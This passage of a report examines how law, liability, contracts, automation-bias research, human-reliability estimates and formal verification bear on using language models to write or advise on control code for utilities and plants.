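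A company that did not build an AI system can still take on all of this. Under Article 25, it becomes the provider if it puts its brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. The table applies these rules to a water utility that is a designated critical entity.

| Arrangement | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
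| A vendor sells AI that closes valves when it detects a burst pipe | Vendor | Utility |
| An integrator builds such a system on a general-purpose model and sells it under its own name | Integrator | Utility |
| An integrator resells the vendor's system under the integrator's brand | Integrator | Utility |
| The utility's own engineers connect a general-purpose assistant to the valves | Utility | Utility |

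In the last arrangement, the assistant's developer may try to avoid responsibility by banning high-risk uses in its terms. According to the European Commission's draft, such a ban fails if the rest of the marketing promotes those uses or presents the product as suitable for almost everything. An industrial vendor that advertises an agent for waterworks could therefore hardly rely on such a ban.

If the ban is clear and consistent, however, the utility may have to manage without the original provider's help. The original provider normally has to supply the new one with documentation, disclose known failure modes and give technical access for testing. The European Union's amended Article 25 removes this duty where the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. A utility that ignores the ban could therefore have to give regulators a full technical file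 on a model it can't inspect.

The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with the suppliers of its models, tools and components, setting out the information and assistance the suppliers will give. This rule covers general-purpose models even when their developers release them under an open-source licence.

It is still unclear how large a change makes someone a new provider. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain. Integrators that replace the language model in a valve system, or rewrite the model's prompt, would need that guidance most.

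### When the installed controller contains no model

Suppose an engineer at the same utility asks a language model for PLC code that closes a valve when the pressure passes a limit. Colleagues review, test and install the code. The valve logic protects the pipes, so it has a safety function. Whether the high-risk duties apply depends on whether the utility is using an AI system for that function.

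The argument that they don't apply starts with the Act's definition, under which an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs. The PLC doesn't infer anything, because it only compares a pressure reading with a number and executes the same instructions on every cycle. Matheson's *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on Definition of an AI System* notes that basic data processing falls outside the definition. The language model is certainly an AI system, but it was never a component of the waterworks, and the engineer may have closed the chat months before anyone installed the code. Article 14 would also have little to apply to, since the model would produce no output during operation for anyone to override.

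The opposing argument relies on Recital 12, which excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons", because here a model wrote the rules. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) cover both the building and the use of a system, and Privacy World's *The ReAIlity of What an AI System Is* (2025) explains that inference can take place while developers build it. If machine learning derives a shut-off rule from years of pressure records, and engineers then freeze the rule and load it into the PLC, that controller could still count as an AI system even though it no longer learns. It would be odd if equally opaque valve logic fell outside the Act because a language model had written it.

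The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the frozen rule comes from training on pressure data and its thresholds may have no other justification. Generated code is an ordinary program, which an engineer can read, correct and justify from the specification. Once the engineer has done this, it is reasonable to treat the rules as the engineer's, so the high-risk duties seem not to apply. This too is an inference from the text, since none of the Commission's examples addresses the case and no court appears to have ruled on it.

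The answer would probably change if an agent rewrote the valve code every night from the day's measurements and loaded it automatically, because writing the code would then be part of running the waterworks. According to Mondaq, the draft guidelines assess linked and agentic systems as a whole so that providers can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts.

Providers and deployers of any AI system must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, even when an engineer uses the system for only a single chat. Since the Omnibus, employers no longer have to ensure that staff have a sufficient level of knowledge.

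### Compensation in the EU

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive matters more for the no-model case because it covers all software, whether a person or a model wrote it. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive, which left unclear whether software counted as a product.

Member states have until the same date to write the directive into national law, and Germany's justice ministry published a draft in September 2025. If a country is late, an injured person generally can't invoke the directive directly against a private company and would have to persuade a court to interpret existing national law in line with it.

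Liability is strict, so the injured person must prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Suppose the heater supplies a block of flats and its temperature swings scald a tenant. The company that made the heating system is liable if the system was defective. The maker of a defective component, such as the controller's software, is liable too, and the tenant can claim the full amount from either.

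The language model's developer is harder to hold liable. According to the directive's preamble, information, such as "the mere source code of software", is not a product. A proposed gain of 2.4 looks like information. The tenant's lawyer could argue that the assistant that proposed it is software, and therefore a product that is itself defective. No court has settled this under the new rules, because they do not apply yet.

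Electricity also counts as a product, as it did under the old directive. In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held a grid operator liable as a manufacturer after excess voltage damaged a household's appliances. A utility that followed a model's bad switching advice could be liable in the same way, even if its staff had checked the advice carefully.

The new evidence rules favour injured people. Once the tenant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the company refuses, if the product breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the tenant may only need to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut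 each presumption. The lack of a measure required by Article 14 of the AI Act might count as a breach of mandatory safety rules, in which case it could help the tenant claim compensation.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. It excludes damage to the defective product itself or to property used only for professional purposes, and purely financial loss. A company whose factory stands idle after a blackout therefore cannot claim under it. The directive also excludes nuclear accidents covered by international conventions, which generally make the plant's operator liable no matter who contributed to the accident.

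In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October. The idle factory therefore has to rely on a contract or on national law.

### Negligence and product liability in the United States

American liability law is mostly state law. To win a negligence case, the injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and caused harm by breaching it. Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test for breach in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

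B < P · L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Say it costs $200 to check the heater's gain at low flow, and skipping the check creates a 2% risk of $50,000 in damage. The expected loss is $1,000, so the engineer should have done the check. Juries rarely calculate this way, but the formula shows why "the model recommended it" is a poor defence. The check costs the same whoever proposed the gain.

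A utility may owe nothing for a blackout even if it was careless. Many states bar negligence claims for purely financial loss. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court ruled that Con Edison owed no duty to a tenant who fell on dark stairs in his building's common areas during New York City's 1977 blackout, because his landlord was the customer for those areas. In 2023, Texas's Supreme Court ruled that ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, has sovereign immunity. If a model's advice contributed to a blackout, many of the people harmed might have nobody to sue.

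Strict product liability does not require proof of carelessness, but American courts have traditionally limited it to tangible goods. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. The court distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that software might also be a product. A model's explanation of dead time resembles the mushroom guide, but ready-to-load PLC code is closer to the chart and so might count as a product.

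Courts have begun to consider how product liability law applies to chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed so far as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. No court appears to have decided who pays when a language model's control code or advice damages infrastructure.

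A 2025 California law, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a lawsuit that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation or foreseeability. A Montana law from the same year requires companies that let an AI system control critical infrastructure to write a reasonable risk management policy. A plaintiff could use the lack of one as evidence of carelessness.

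### What the contracts exclude

Between companies, contracts often decide who bears the loss. In its December 2024 terms of use for individuals, OpenAI tells users not to rely on output "as a sole source of truth or factual information" and to evaluate it before use. The terms cap OpenAI's liability at $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. An engineer who pays $20 a month and gets the heater's gain from ChatGPT could recover at most $240 under that cap. Large customers can negotiate other terms.

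Industrial vendors wrote similar clauses long before language models. Rockwell Automation's manuals carry a notice that the company "cannot assume responsibility or liability for actual use based on the examples and diagrams". The company's reason is that every installation is different, and that reason applies to generated code too.

US courts usually enforce liability caps between businesses, though many states make an exception for gross negligence. A cap does not bind people outside the contract, and the EU's directive forbids companies from using a contract to exclude their liability to an injured person. The scalded tenant can therefore recover in full from the heating company. The company can then seek reimbursement from the integrator, whose contract may limit its liability to the price of the project. The integrator can in turn seek reimbursement from a developer, whose limit may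 be a year's subscription fees. If the damages are €300,000 and the integrator's cap is €40,000, the heating company must cover the remaining €260,000.

An integrator's insurance may not cover claims arising from generative AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude such claims. An integrator with one of these clauses in its policy could lose its cover because one engineer used a chatbot to write a valve sequence.

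## How reliably do people catch a model's errors?

People such as the control engineer who reviews a gain or the operator who approves a switching action largely determine whether a mistake reaches the plant. Contracts and insurance cover only who pays for it. Psychologists were testing people in similar checking roles long before language models existed. Many participants missed errors they had the information to catch, although few were trained plant operators.

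### Acting on wrong advice and missing what nobody flagged

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice. For example, a control engineer might approve the heater's gain of 2.4 because a model proposed it, without checking it at low flow. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation didn't report it. If CAISO's outage tool doesn't flag two conflicting maintenance requests, a reviewer who reads only the flagged requests will miss the conflict.

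A reviewer can compare wrong advice with measurements or a procedure, but when the model omits something, nothing on the screen prompts the reviewer to look for it. References under each answer therefore help people catch wrong advice more than omissions.

A person who accepts a wrong answer might have made the same mistake alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, describes a stricter measure of automation bias that counts only cases where someone first judges correctly and then accepts wrong advice. In an earlier experiment, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their overall accuracy, but their automation bias rate on this measure was 7%. Time pressure didn't make such reversals more frequent, though it seemed to make them more severe.

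### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automating a process can make the operator's remaining work harder. Designers automate because they consider operators unreliable, but still rely on them for the tasks that are too hard to automate. The operator's two main jobs are then to watch the automation and to take over when it fails.

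Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people can't keep their attention on a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. If engineers installed a computer because it decides better than the operator, even an attentive operator may be unable to tell whether a particular decision is right, and can judge only whether it looks acceptable.

Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without practice. An operator who adjusts a process every day learns how quickly it responds and which readings move together. Bainbridge argued that people recall this knowledge more easily when they use it often, and develop it only by acting and seeing the result. Operators also need to know what the process has been doing recently. She noted that those running a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its current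 state. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. Her last irony is that the most reliable automation may require the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice.

Evidence from medicine fits this argument. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one such growth fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop.

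*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 52 mostly junior software engineers learned an unfamiliar code library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those without. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a reviewer of generated code needs most. A utility that gives routine PLC programming to a model may have good reviewers today because they spent years writing the code themselves, but it's less clear where it will find their replacements.

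*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on software engineering, applies the same reasoning to agents that pass only difficult cases to a person. That person does little of the routine work that would prepare them for these rare, hard decisions. The same could happen to CAISO's reviewers if they began reading only the outage requests that the agents could not resolve.

### What the early experiments found

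Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simulated flying task. Some had an automated aid that reported events and recommended actions, and all had gauges that were always correct. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid recommended something that contradicted the gauges, students followed the aid 65% of the time.

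Professional experience gave limited protection against false warnings. In a 1998 simulator study of 25 airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, a message warned of an engine fire while the other indicators showed a normal engine. Every pilot who dealt with this event shut the engine down. Many later remembered a second sign of fire that had not been there.

People also catch fewer errors when they have other tasks to do, especially if the automation's reliability is constant. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 volunteers use a flight simulation in which an automated system watched the engines and sometimes missed a fault. When the volunteers also had to steer and manage fuel, those whose automation had constant reliability caught about a third of its failures, while those whose automation alternated between high and low reliability caught about 82%. When watching the engines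 was the only task, people caught nearly all the failures.

People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. In a simulated luggage search by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in a hundred did. If this applies to plant reviews, reviewers will catch a smaller share of a model's mistakes as the model improves. The number of mistakes that get through could still fall, because the model would make fewer.

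### People who review language models

An experiment with physicians resembles the situation of an engineer who asks a model for a diagnosis. Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, and asked them to diagnose six written cases. Half saw ChatGPT advice without errors. The other half saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and were free to ignore it. The first group scored 85% on average and the second 73%, so the training did not fully protect physicians from bad advice.

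In an experiment by Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2025), 29 experts reviewed programs that contained planted faults, some with a review already written by a language model and some without. Those who started from the model's review concentrated on the lines it had mentioned. They found more minor problems than those who worked without it, but no more serious ones, and they saved no time. This suggests that a model's list of suspicious lines in a PLC program could draw reviewers' attention away from the rest of the program.

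The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra work, and people with more favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer. Control-room screens could create the same problem, for instance if accepting a recommendation takes one click but rejecting it requires a written reason.

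Explanations don't reliably help people notice errors. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) showed 308 participants a language model's answers to factual questions. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources or its explanation contradicted itself. The finding about sources gives some support to CAISO's use of references, provided that reviewers have time to open them.

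### Do trained people do better?

Experiments with members of the public may exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. The four that didn't find the bias all used experts on tasks that matched their work. Some studies did find the bias in experts doing familiar tasks, but their evidence was much weaker. A reactor operator whose licence is at risk doesn't have the same reason to rush as an online worker paid by the task.

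*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports a military experiment with a similar result. Participants from West Point, the US Army's academy, were less likely than the general public to follow wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks. Neither a background in AI nor beliefs about it made a significant difference.

Experts can still miss a model's errors. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group judged 82% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and only 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group's accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

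Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) studied professional nuclear plant operators in a realistic simulator and did not find the trade-off that laboratory studies suggest, in which more automation improves routine performance but leaves people less prepared when it fails. The automation in their study followed fixed rules, however, and a language model can fail in ways that are harder to anticipate.

No published experiment appears to have measured how often certified grid operators, licensed reactor operators or experienced process operators catch a language model's wrong advice. The experiments above also do not show how well people catch errors after a year of mostly correct answers, since most lasted hours or less.

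Network operations, where engineers keep computer networks and cloud services running, resemble grid control in some respects and have adopted language models faster. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) reviewed 185 records on the subject, with searches up to the end of August 2026. They found no study focused mainly on the long-term human factors of a language-model agent in operation. There is therefore no direct evidence on whether people who supervise such an agent become less attentive over time or lose the ability to do its work. Any specific detection rate given for a control room is an extrapolation from another field.

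### How much does a second checker add?

Engineers in the nuclear industry have long needed estimates of human error rates, even where they had little data. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) sets out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which assigns a probability of failure to each task and adjusts it when one task influences the next. The figures below come from the 1980 draft.

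Swain and Guttmann estimate that someone doing a routine check of another person's work misses an error 10% of the time with a checklist or written procedure and 20% of the time without one. They estimate 5% for a special, one-off check, because the checker is more alert, and 1% for a check that involves taking a measurement oneself.

Suppose a model's proposals for a plant contain 1,000 errors over several years, and one reviewer misses 10% of them. Then 100 get through. If a second reviewer also misses 10%, and the two reviews are completely independent, the second reviewer catches 90 of those 100 errors and 10 get through:

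0.1 · 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%

Independence means that the first reviewer's failure says nothing about whether the second will fail. This is rare when people check each other's work. THERP therefore moves the second reviewer's miss rate part of the way from its original value towards 100%:

second miss rate = d + (1 − d) · p

Here p is the rate at which the second reviewer would miss errors if the reviews were independent, and d is the degree of dependence. For high dependence, d is one half, which gives (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55. The second reviewer misses 55 of the 100 errors the first missed, so 5.5% of all errors get past both reviewers.

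| Dependence | d | Second reviewer misses | Errors that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10% | 1% |
| Low | 1/20 | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | 1/2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

Swain and Guttmann recommend assuming high dependence between successive checkers and rounding the second checker's miss rate to 50%. For routine work, they assume no benefit from a third. In an experiment they mention, experienced inspectors at an electronics plant found 45% of defects in the first inspection and about 15% more in each of the next two. After the sixth inspection, they found essentially nothing new. The inspectors knew they were in an experiment and treated it as a challenge, so Swain and Guttmann expect checkers in an ordinary plant to do worse.

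### Why two reviews can fail together

In THERP, two checks are more dependent when they are close together in time and space, when they concern the same equipment, and when the people doing them have similar training, status and responsibilities. A checker who expects a colleague's work to be correct is more likely to overlook a visible error. The same could happen when someone checks the work of a model that is usually right.

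Swain and Guttmann illustrate dependence with a tax return. Someone who adds a column of figures twice in the same direction is likely to repeat a mistake. Adding the column in the other direction makes the second attempt more independent, and waiting a day helps further. But if the instructions are ambiguous, the person will probably misread them the same way the next day. An accountant who receives a false but believable list of expenses can't detect the problem, however carefully they calculate. In the heater case, two engineers who examine the same response curve from the 10-second test are in the accountant's position, because the curve doesn't show the night-time delay.

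People can also stop carrying out a check that the procedure still requires. Swain and Guttmann saw this at a factory where an inspector was supposed to look up the required tightness of a bolt and then watch an assembler tighten it to that value. Instead, the inspector asked the assembler for the value. The assembler then tightened the bolt, watching the inspector rather than the meter, until the inspector said it was fine. A risk analyst who assumed this inspection caught 90% of errors would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of ten.

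An engineer who asks the model to explain its own code and then approves the explanation is still relying on the model's understanding of that code. Separate models can also make the same mistake, and test properties generated with the code can reflect the same misunderstanding as the code. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* recommends that agents turn raw logs into evidence that people can review more easily. This saves time, but two reviewers who read the same summary both depend on what the agent included. The second review would be more useful if that reviewer had the original measurements.

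Even reviewers who never meet can miss the same errors because some errors are harder to see. Suppose that 90% of a model's errors are obvious and 10% are subtle. Each reviewer misses 2% of the obvious ones and 82% of the subtle ones, which makes 10% overall. If their reviews of any given error are independent, the share that passes both is:

0.9 · 0.02² + 0.1 · 0.82² = 0.068, or 6.8%

That is nearly seven times the 1% you would get by simply multiplying the overall rates, and almost all the remaining errors are subtle. A different kind of check, such as a simulation at low flow, would help more here than another reader.

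### How far to trust these numbers

The THERP figures show how dependence works, but they can't be used to predict how many of a language model's errors people at a plant will miss. Swain and Guttmann had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants. They extrapolated from factory inspections, in which people found between 30% and 90% of defects, and from their experience in weapons production. They estimate that a checker misses 10% of errors, with a range of 5% to 50%. Under high dependence, the share of errors that passes two such checkers could therefore range from about 2.6% to 37.5%.

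They also assume that the checker can see the fault directly, without interpreting anything. That holds for a valve in the wrong position, but judging whether a program handles a slow gripper correctly is much harder. A reviewer might miss far more than 10% of such errors.

Yang and Park (2026) note in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the values assigned to the degrees of dependence had no documented justification, and that analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. They began to estimate the values from an experiment in which student operators started up a simulated reactor. Across eight pairs of actions by the same operator, the degree of dependence ranged from about 20% to 100%.

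These estimates are preliminary and concern consecutive actions, not two people checking the same work. Each is based on only 12 to 16 trials, and both actions failed in just one or two of them. The published results omit pairs of actions that never failed together, which probably makes dependence look higher than it is. Yang and Park couldn't use the professional operators' results because the professionals rarely made mistakes on such a simple simulator.

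### Green's objection to oversight policies

If people often miss errors, a rule that requires human oversight may create confidence that nobody has earned. Ben Green makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after examining 41 policies that prescribe some form of oversight. His subject is government decisions, in areas such as criminal justice and welfare, and his argument has two steps:

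1. The evidence suggests that people can't perform the oversight that the policies expect of them. They follow wrong advice, override good advice, and often can't tell which is which.
2. The policies therefore make flawed algorithms look acceptable without correcting them. They also let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the front-line staff who approve the output.

In a plant, the second step would create a moral crumple zone before any accident happened. A vendor could answer doubts about an unreliable assistant by saying that the operator always decides. The vendor would rely more on the operator when the assistant was weaker, even though nobody has tested how well the operator can correct it.

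Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to explain why it is appropriate and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. For a utility, this could mean testing its operators with realistic wrong recommendations before giving them a control-room assistant. If they caught too few, the utility would have to improve the assistant, change the procedure or give up the plan.

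In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price agree that lawmakers often add a person without considering whether the person can succeed. But they argue that a person can serve purposes other than correcting errors, such as keeping a service running when the machine fails, slowing down a hasty decision, or being accountable to those affected. They want laws to state which purpose the person serves and to provide the means for it. A shift operator who can't judge a model's reasoning may still be essential when the model stops working.

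Imperfect oversight can also be worth having. A reviewer who misses 30% of dangerous recommendations still stops the other 70%. Green's objection is strongest when a company uses that reviewer to justify a tool it would otherwise consider too dangerous. It applies less to offline use, where tests and calculations don't depend on someone staying alert.

### Measures that help, and what they cost

If an engineer writes down an acceptable range for the heater's gain before seeing the model's proposal, a value outside that range will stand out. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this approach and two others that force people to think, with 199 participants who used AI suggestions to plan healthier meals. As a group, the three approaches reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped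 most.

Having people record their own judgement before they see the model's can also make them reject good advice. In a study of 19 veterinary radiologists (Fogliato et al., 2022), those who had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Forming an independent judgement also takes time, which may remove most of the benefit of using a model. The measure therefore makes more sense for a decision to open a breaker than for each of several hundred routine outage requests.

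Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 students to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, the aid deliberately gave some students wrong diagnoses, while others only heard that it could be wrong. Those who had experienced the errors later checked more of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, but not all of them. Experience seems to work better than a warning, so telling operators about automation bias may not be enough to prepare them.

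Airport security inserts images of fictional weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners see at work. A plant could do something similar with generated code by having reviewers practise on deliberately faulty programs like those in the PLCWorld study. This would also let the plant estimate how many faults its reviewers miss. If a reviewer finds 34 of 40 planted faults, the miss rate is 15%, though with so few faults the true rate could plausibly be between 7% and 29%.

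Planted errors take time to create, and they measure only how well people find errors that somebody thought of. An operator in a live control room might act on one, so it is safer to use them in a simulator. Frequent drills may also make reviewers suspicious of correct advice, and if someone forgets to remove a planted fault from a program, the program is left with a real fault.

Before CAISO introduced its agents, analysts spent an average of about three and a half minutes on each outage request. If a grid operator cut that time to a tenth but still required a person to approve every request, analysts would have about 20 seconds for each and would mostly just approve them. The operator could instead send people fewer requests and give them more time for each, but then nobody would review the rest individually.

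*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating people between assisted and unassisted work, and dividing long or high-stakes supervision among several people so that they can rest. Unassisted work also preserves the skills that Bainbridge worried operators would lose. She suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short time on each shift, or practise on a simulator where this is impractical. Rotating people and dividing supervision both cost money, and something can be forgotten at every handover. A small waterworks with one operator on duty at night can't rotate anyone.

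The same paper lists signs that reviewers have stopped paying attention. They may approve as many requests as before in less time, or no longer ask for more information when the stakes are higher. A supervisor can find these patterns in ordinary approval logs, but they don't prove that anyone has missed an error. A reviewer may have been fast because that night's requests were easy. If managers used the figures to discipline people, reviewers could learn to leave each request open for an extra minute without reading it.

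## How should engineers check a model's work before it is installed?

Engineers can look for mistakes in a model's offline work by reading it, compiling it, proving properties of it and running it against a simulated plant. Each check finds only certain kinds of error, so engineers need to use several. The sequence below is for PLC code, and companies may divide responsibility for the steps differently.

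| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written requirements | Misunderstandings about what the plant needs | Needs that nobody thought of | Process engineer, with an operator |
| Compilation and static checks | Invalid code, wrong data types, outputs that no line sets | Valid code that does the wrong thing | Engineer who accepts the model's code |
| Formal verification | Input sequences that break a stated rule | Unstated rules, faulty sensors, the physics of the plant | Control engineer who did not produce the code |
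| Closed-loop simulation | Wrong timing, deadlocks, poor tuning | Whatever the simulated plant leaves out | Integrator, using operating ranges from the asset owner |
| Hardware tests | Slow scans, bad restarts, communication faults | Wiring and process behaviour on site | Integrator, with the asset owner as witness |
| Supervised commissioning | Swapped cables, sticking valves, real delays | Conditions that don't occur that week | Asset owner's commissioning engineer, with the operator on shift |
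| Tested way back to the old version | A backup that no longer loads or works | Damage done before anyone switches back | Asset owner's maintenance engineer |

Each owner needs the authority to stop the installation. Otherwise a project manager with a deadline can overrule a failed test.

### Requirements that people write

A requirement such as "the pump must not run dry" is too vague to test. An engineer has to specify which signal shows that the inlet valve is open, how quickly the pump must stop when the valve closes, and what should happen if the signal fails. It is best to write this down before asking a model for code, because all the later checks depend on it.

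People should also review the requirements. In *SemaPLC*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had PLC engineers audit a published set of 117 programming tasks. The engineers found wrong constants, contradictions and rules that every program would satisfy, and the team revised 53 of the tasks. Kim and colleagues revised 18 of their 100 PLCWorld task descriptions after four practitioners read them. Plant operators are good reviewers because they know things that aren't in the drawings, such as that a valve closes slowly in winter.

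### What compilers and occasional tests miss

A compiler checks that a program follows the rules of the programming language, and static tools look for suspicious patterns. Both take seconds, but neither can show that the program does what the plant needs.

In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models and four ways of generating code on 301 tasks. About 84% of the programs compiled, but only 72% gave the right outputs on every scan (program cycle). When the models wrote the code directly, the gap between these two rates was about 4 percentage points on tasks with a reference solution of up to 20 lines, and 24 points on those with more than 80 lines.

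Tests can also miss errors if they check outputs too rarely. The researchers examined 157 cases in which a program ran but gave wrong outputs. Checking only every fifth scan would have missed 34 of them, and checking only the last scan would have missed 98. One program was supposed to move four on/off values along by one place, but it overwrote the first value before moving the others, so the new value spread to all four places in a single scan. Two scans later, a reset made the outputs correct again. An error lasting a few milliseconds is harmless in a lamp but could trip a breaker, so tests should record every scan.

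### Proving that a pump stops

Formal verification can cover far more input sequences than any set of tests. Take this invented program, in which ValveOpen is the signal from a switch on the pump's inlet valve:

```
IF Start AND ValveOpen THEN Pump := TRUE; END_IF;
IF Stop THEN Pump := FALSE; END_IF;
```

The pump must never run while the inlet valve is closed. In the program's terms, Pump must be false at the end of every scan in which ValveOpen is false. The program looks right because it checks the valve before starting the pump, and it passes a test that tries to start the pump with the valve closed.

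A model checker is a program that searches for a violation of such a rule. It allows every input to take any value on every scan. Three on/off inputs have eight combinations per scan, which makes more than a billion possible sequences over ten scans. The checker doesn't try them one by one. It translates the program and the rule into a logical formula that is true only if some sequence breaks the rule, and a solver then looks for values that make the formula true. If the solver finds some, the checker returns them as a counterexample:

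| Scan | Start | Stop | ValveOpen | Pump at the end of the scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | off | on | on |
| 2 | off | off | off | on |

The pump starts correctly, but then the valve closes and nothing stops the pump. The engineer can fix this by changing the second line:

```
IF Stop OR NOT ValveOpen THEN Pump := FALSE; END_IF;
```

If the checker now searches ten scans and finds no violation, the rule holds for ten scans, but a PLC may run for years. A method called k-induction covers any number of scans in two steps:

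1. Show that the first k scans obey the rule.
2. Show that whenever k scans in a row obey the rule, the next one does too.

Here k = 1 is enough, because the last line switches the pump off in every scan where the valve isn't open, regardless of what happened before.

The proof covers only signals inside the program. If the switch on the valve sticks in the open position, the program still obeys the rule while the pump runs dry. A program that never starts the pump would also obey the rule, so the engineer should check that the pump can start when it should.

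### What a current verification tool can do

*ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) presents a research tool that produces such proofs for ladder logic and structured text. Engineers choose from five kinds of property, such as two outputs never being on together, and don't need to learn formal logic. The tool gave the expected verdict on all 18 test programs. The researchers also compared it with an older model checker, nuXmv, on safe and faulty versions of four ladder programs. Their tool took less than 0.2 seconds each time. nuXmv took at least about 85 seconds on the programs with two timers and had not finished after 120 seconds on those with eight.

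These results are weak evidence about generated code. Only one of the 18 programs is in structured text, and the researchers wrote it themselves. ESBMC-PLC+ doesn't accept Siemens's dialect of structured text and can't handle decimal numbers in ladder logic. PLCverif, which CERN has used in production since 2019, accepts the Siemens dialect but not ladder logic. ESBMC-PLC+ also treats sensor readings as arbitrary values and has no model of water or heat, so it can't determine whether the heater's temperature will swing.

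A verdict of "safe" can be worthless if it rests on an incorrect model of the program. An earlier version of the tool ignored the timers in a traffic-light program, so the orange light never came on in its model and every safety rule held trivially.

When a tool reports a violation, engineers also have to judge whether the code or the property is wrong. The structured text program is supposed to run one motor first and then switch to another. One property forbids both motors from running together, and another forbids motor B from running while motor A is off. The tool found a violation of the second property. Together, the two properties forbid motor B from ever running, so the second property is probably wrong, although Dantas and colleagues call the violation a real safety defect. An engineer who changed the code to satisfy both properties would have disabled motor B.

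### Why the model should not write its own properties

The gripper program passed verification because the same model had misread the sensor in both the code and the properties. Using a separate chat for each task only partly solves this problem. Chen and colleagues propose a method called CycleGen, in which a model writes tests and then writes five versions of the program without seeing the tests. CycleGen tries to repair versions that don't compile and picks the one that does best on the tests. This raised the share of correct programs from 75% to 83%, so a model's tests can help choose between drafts. But the researchers don't regard these tests as independent, since the model can misread the requirement the same way twice.

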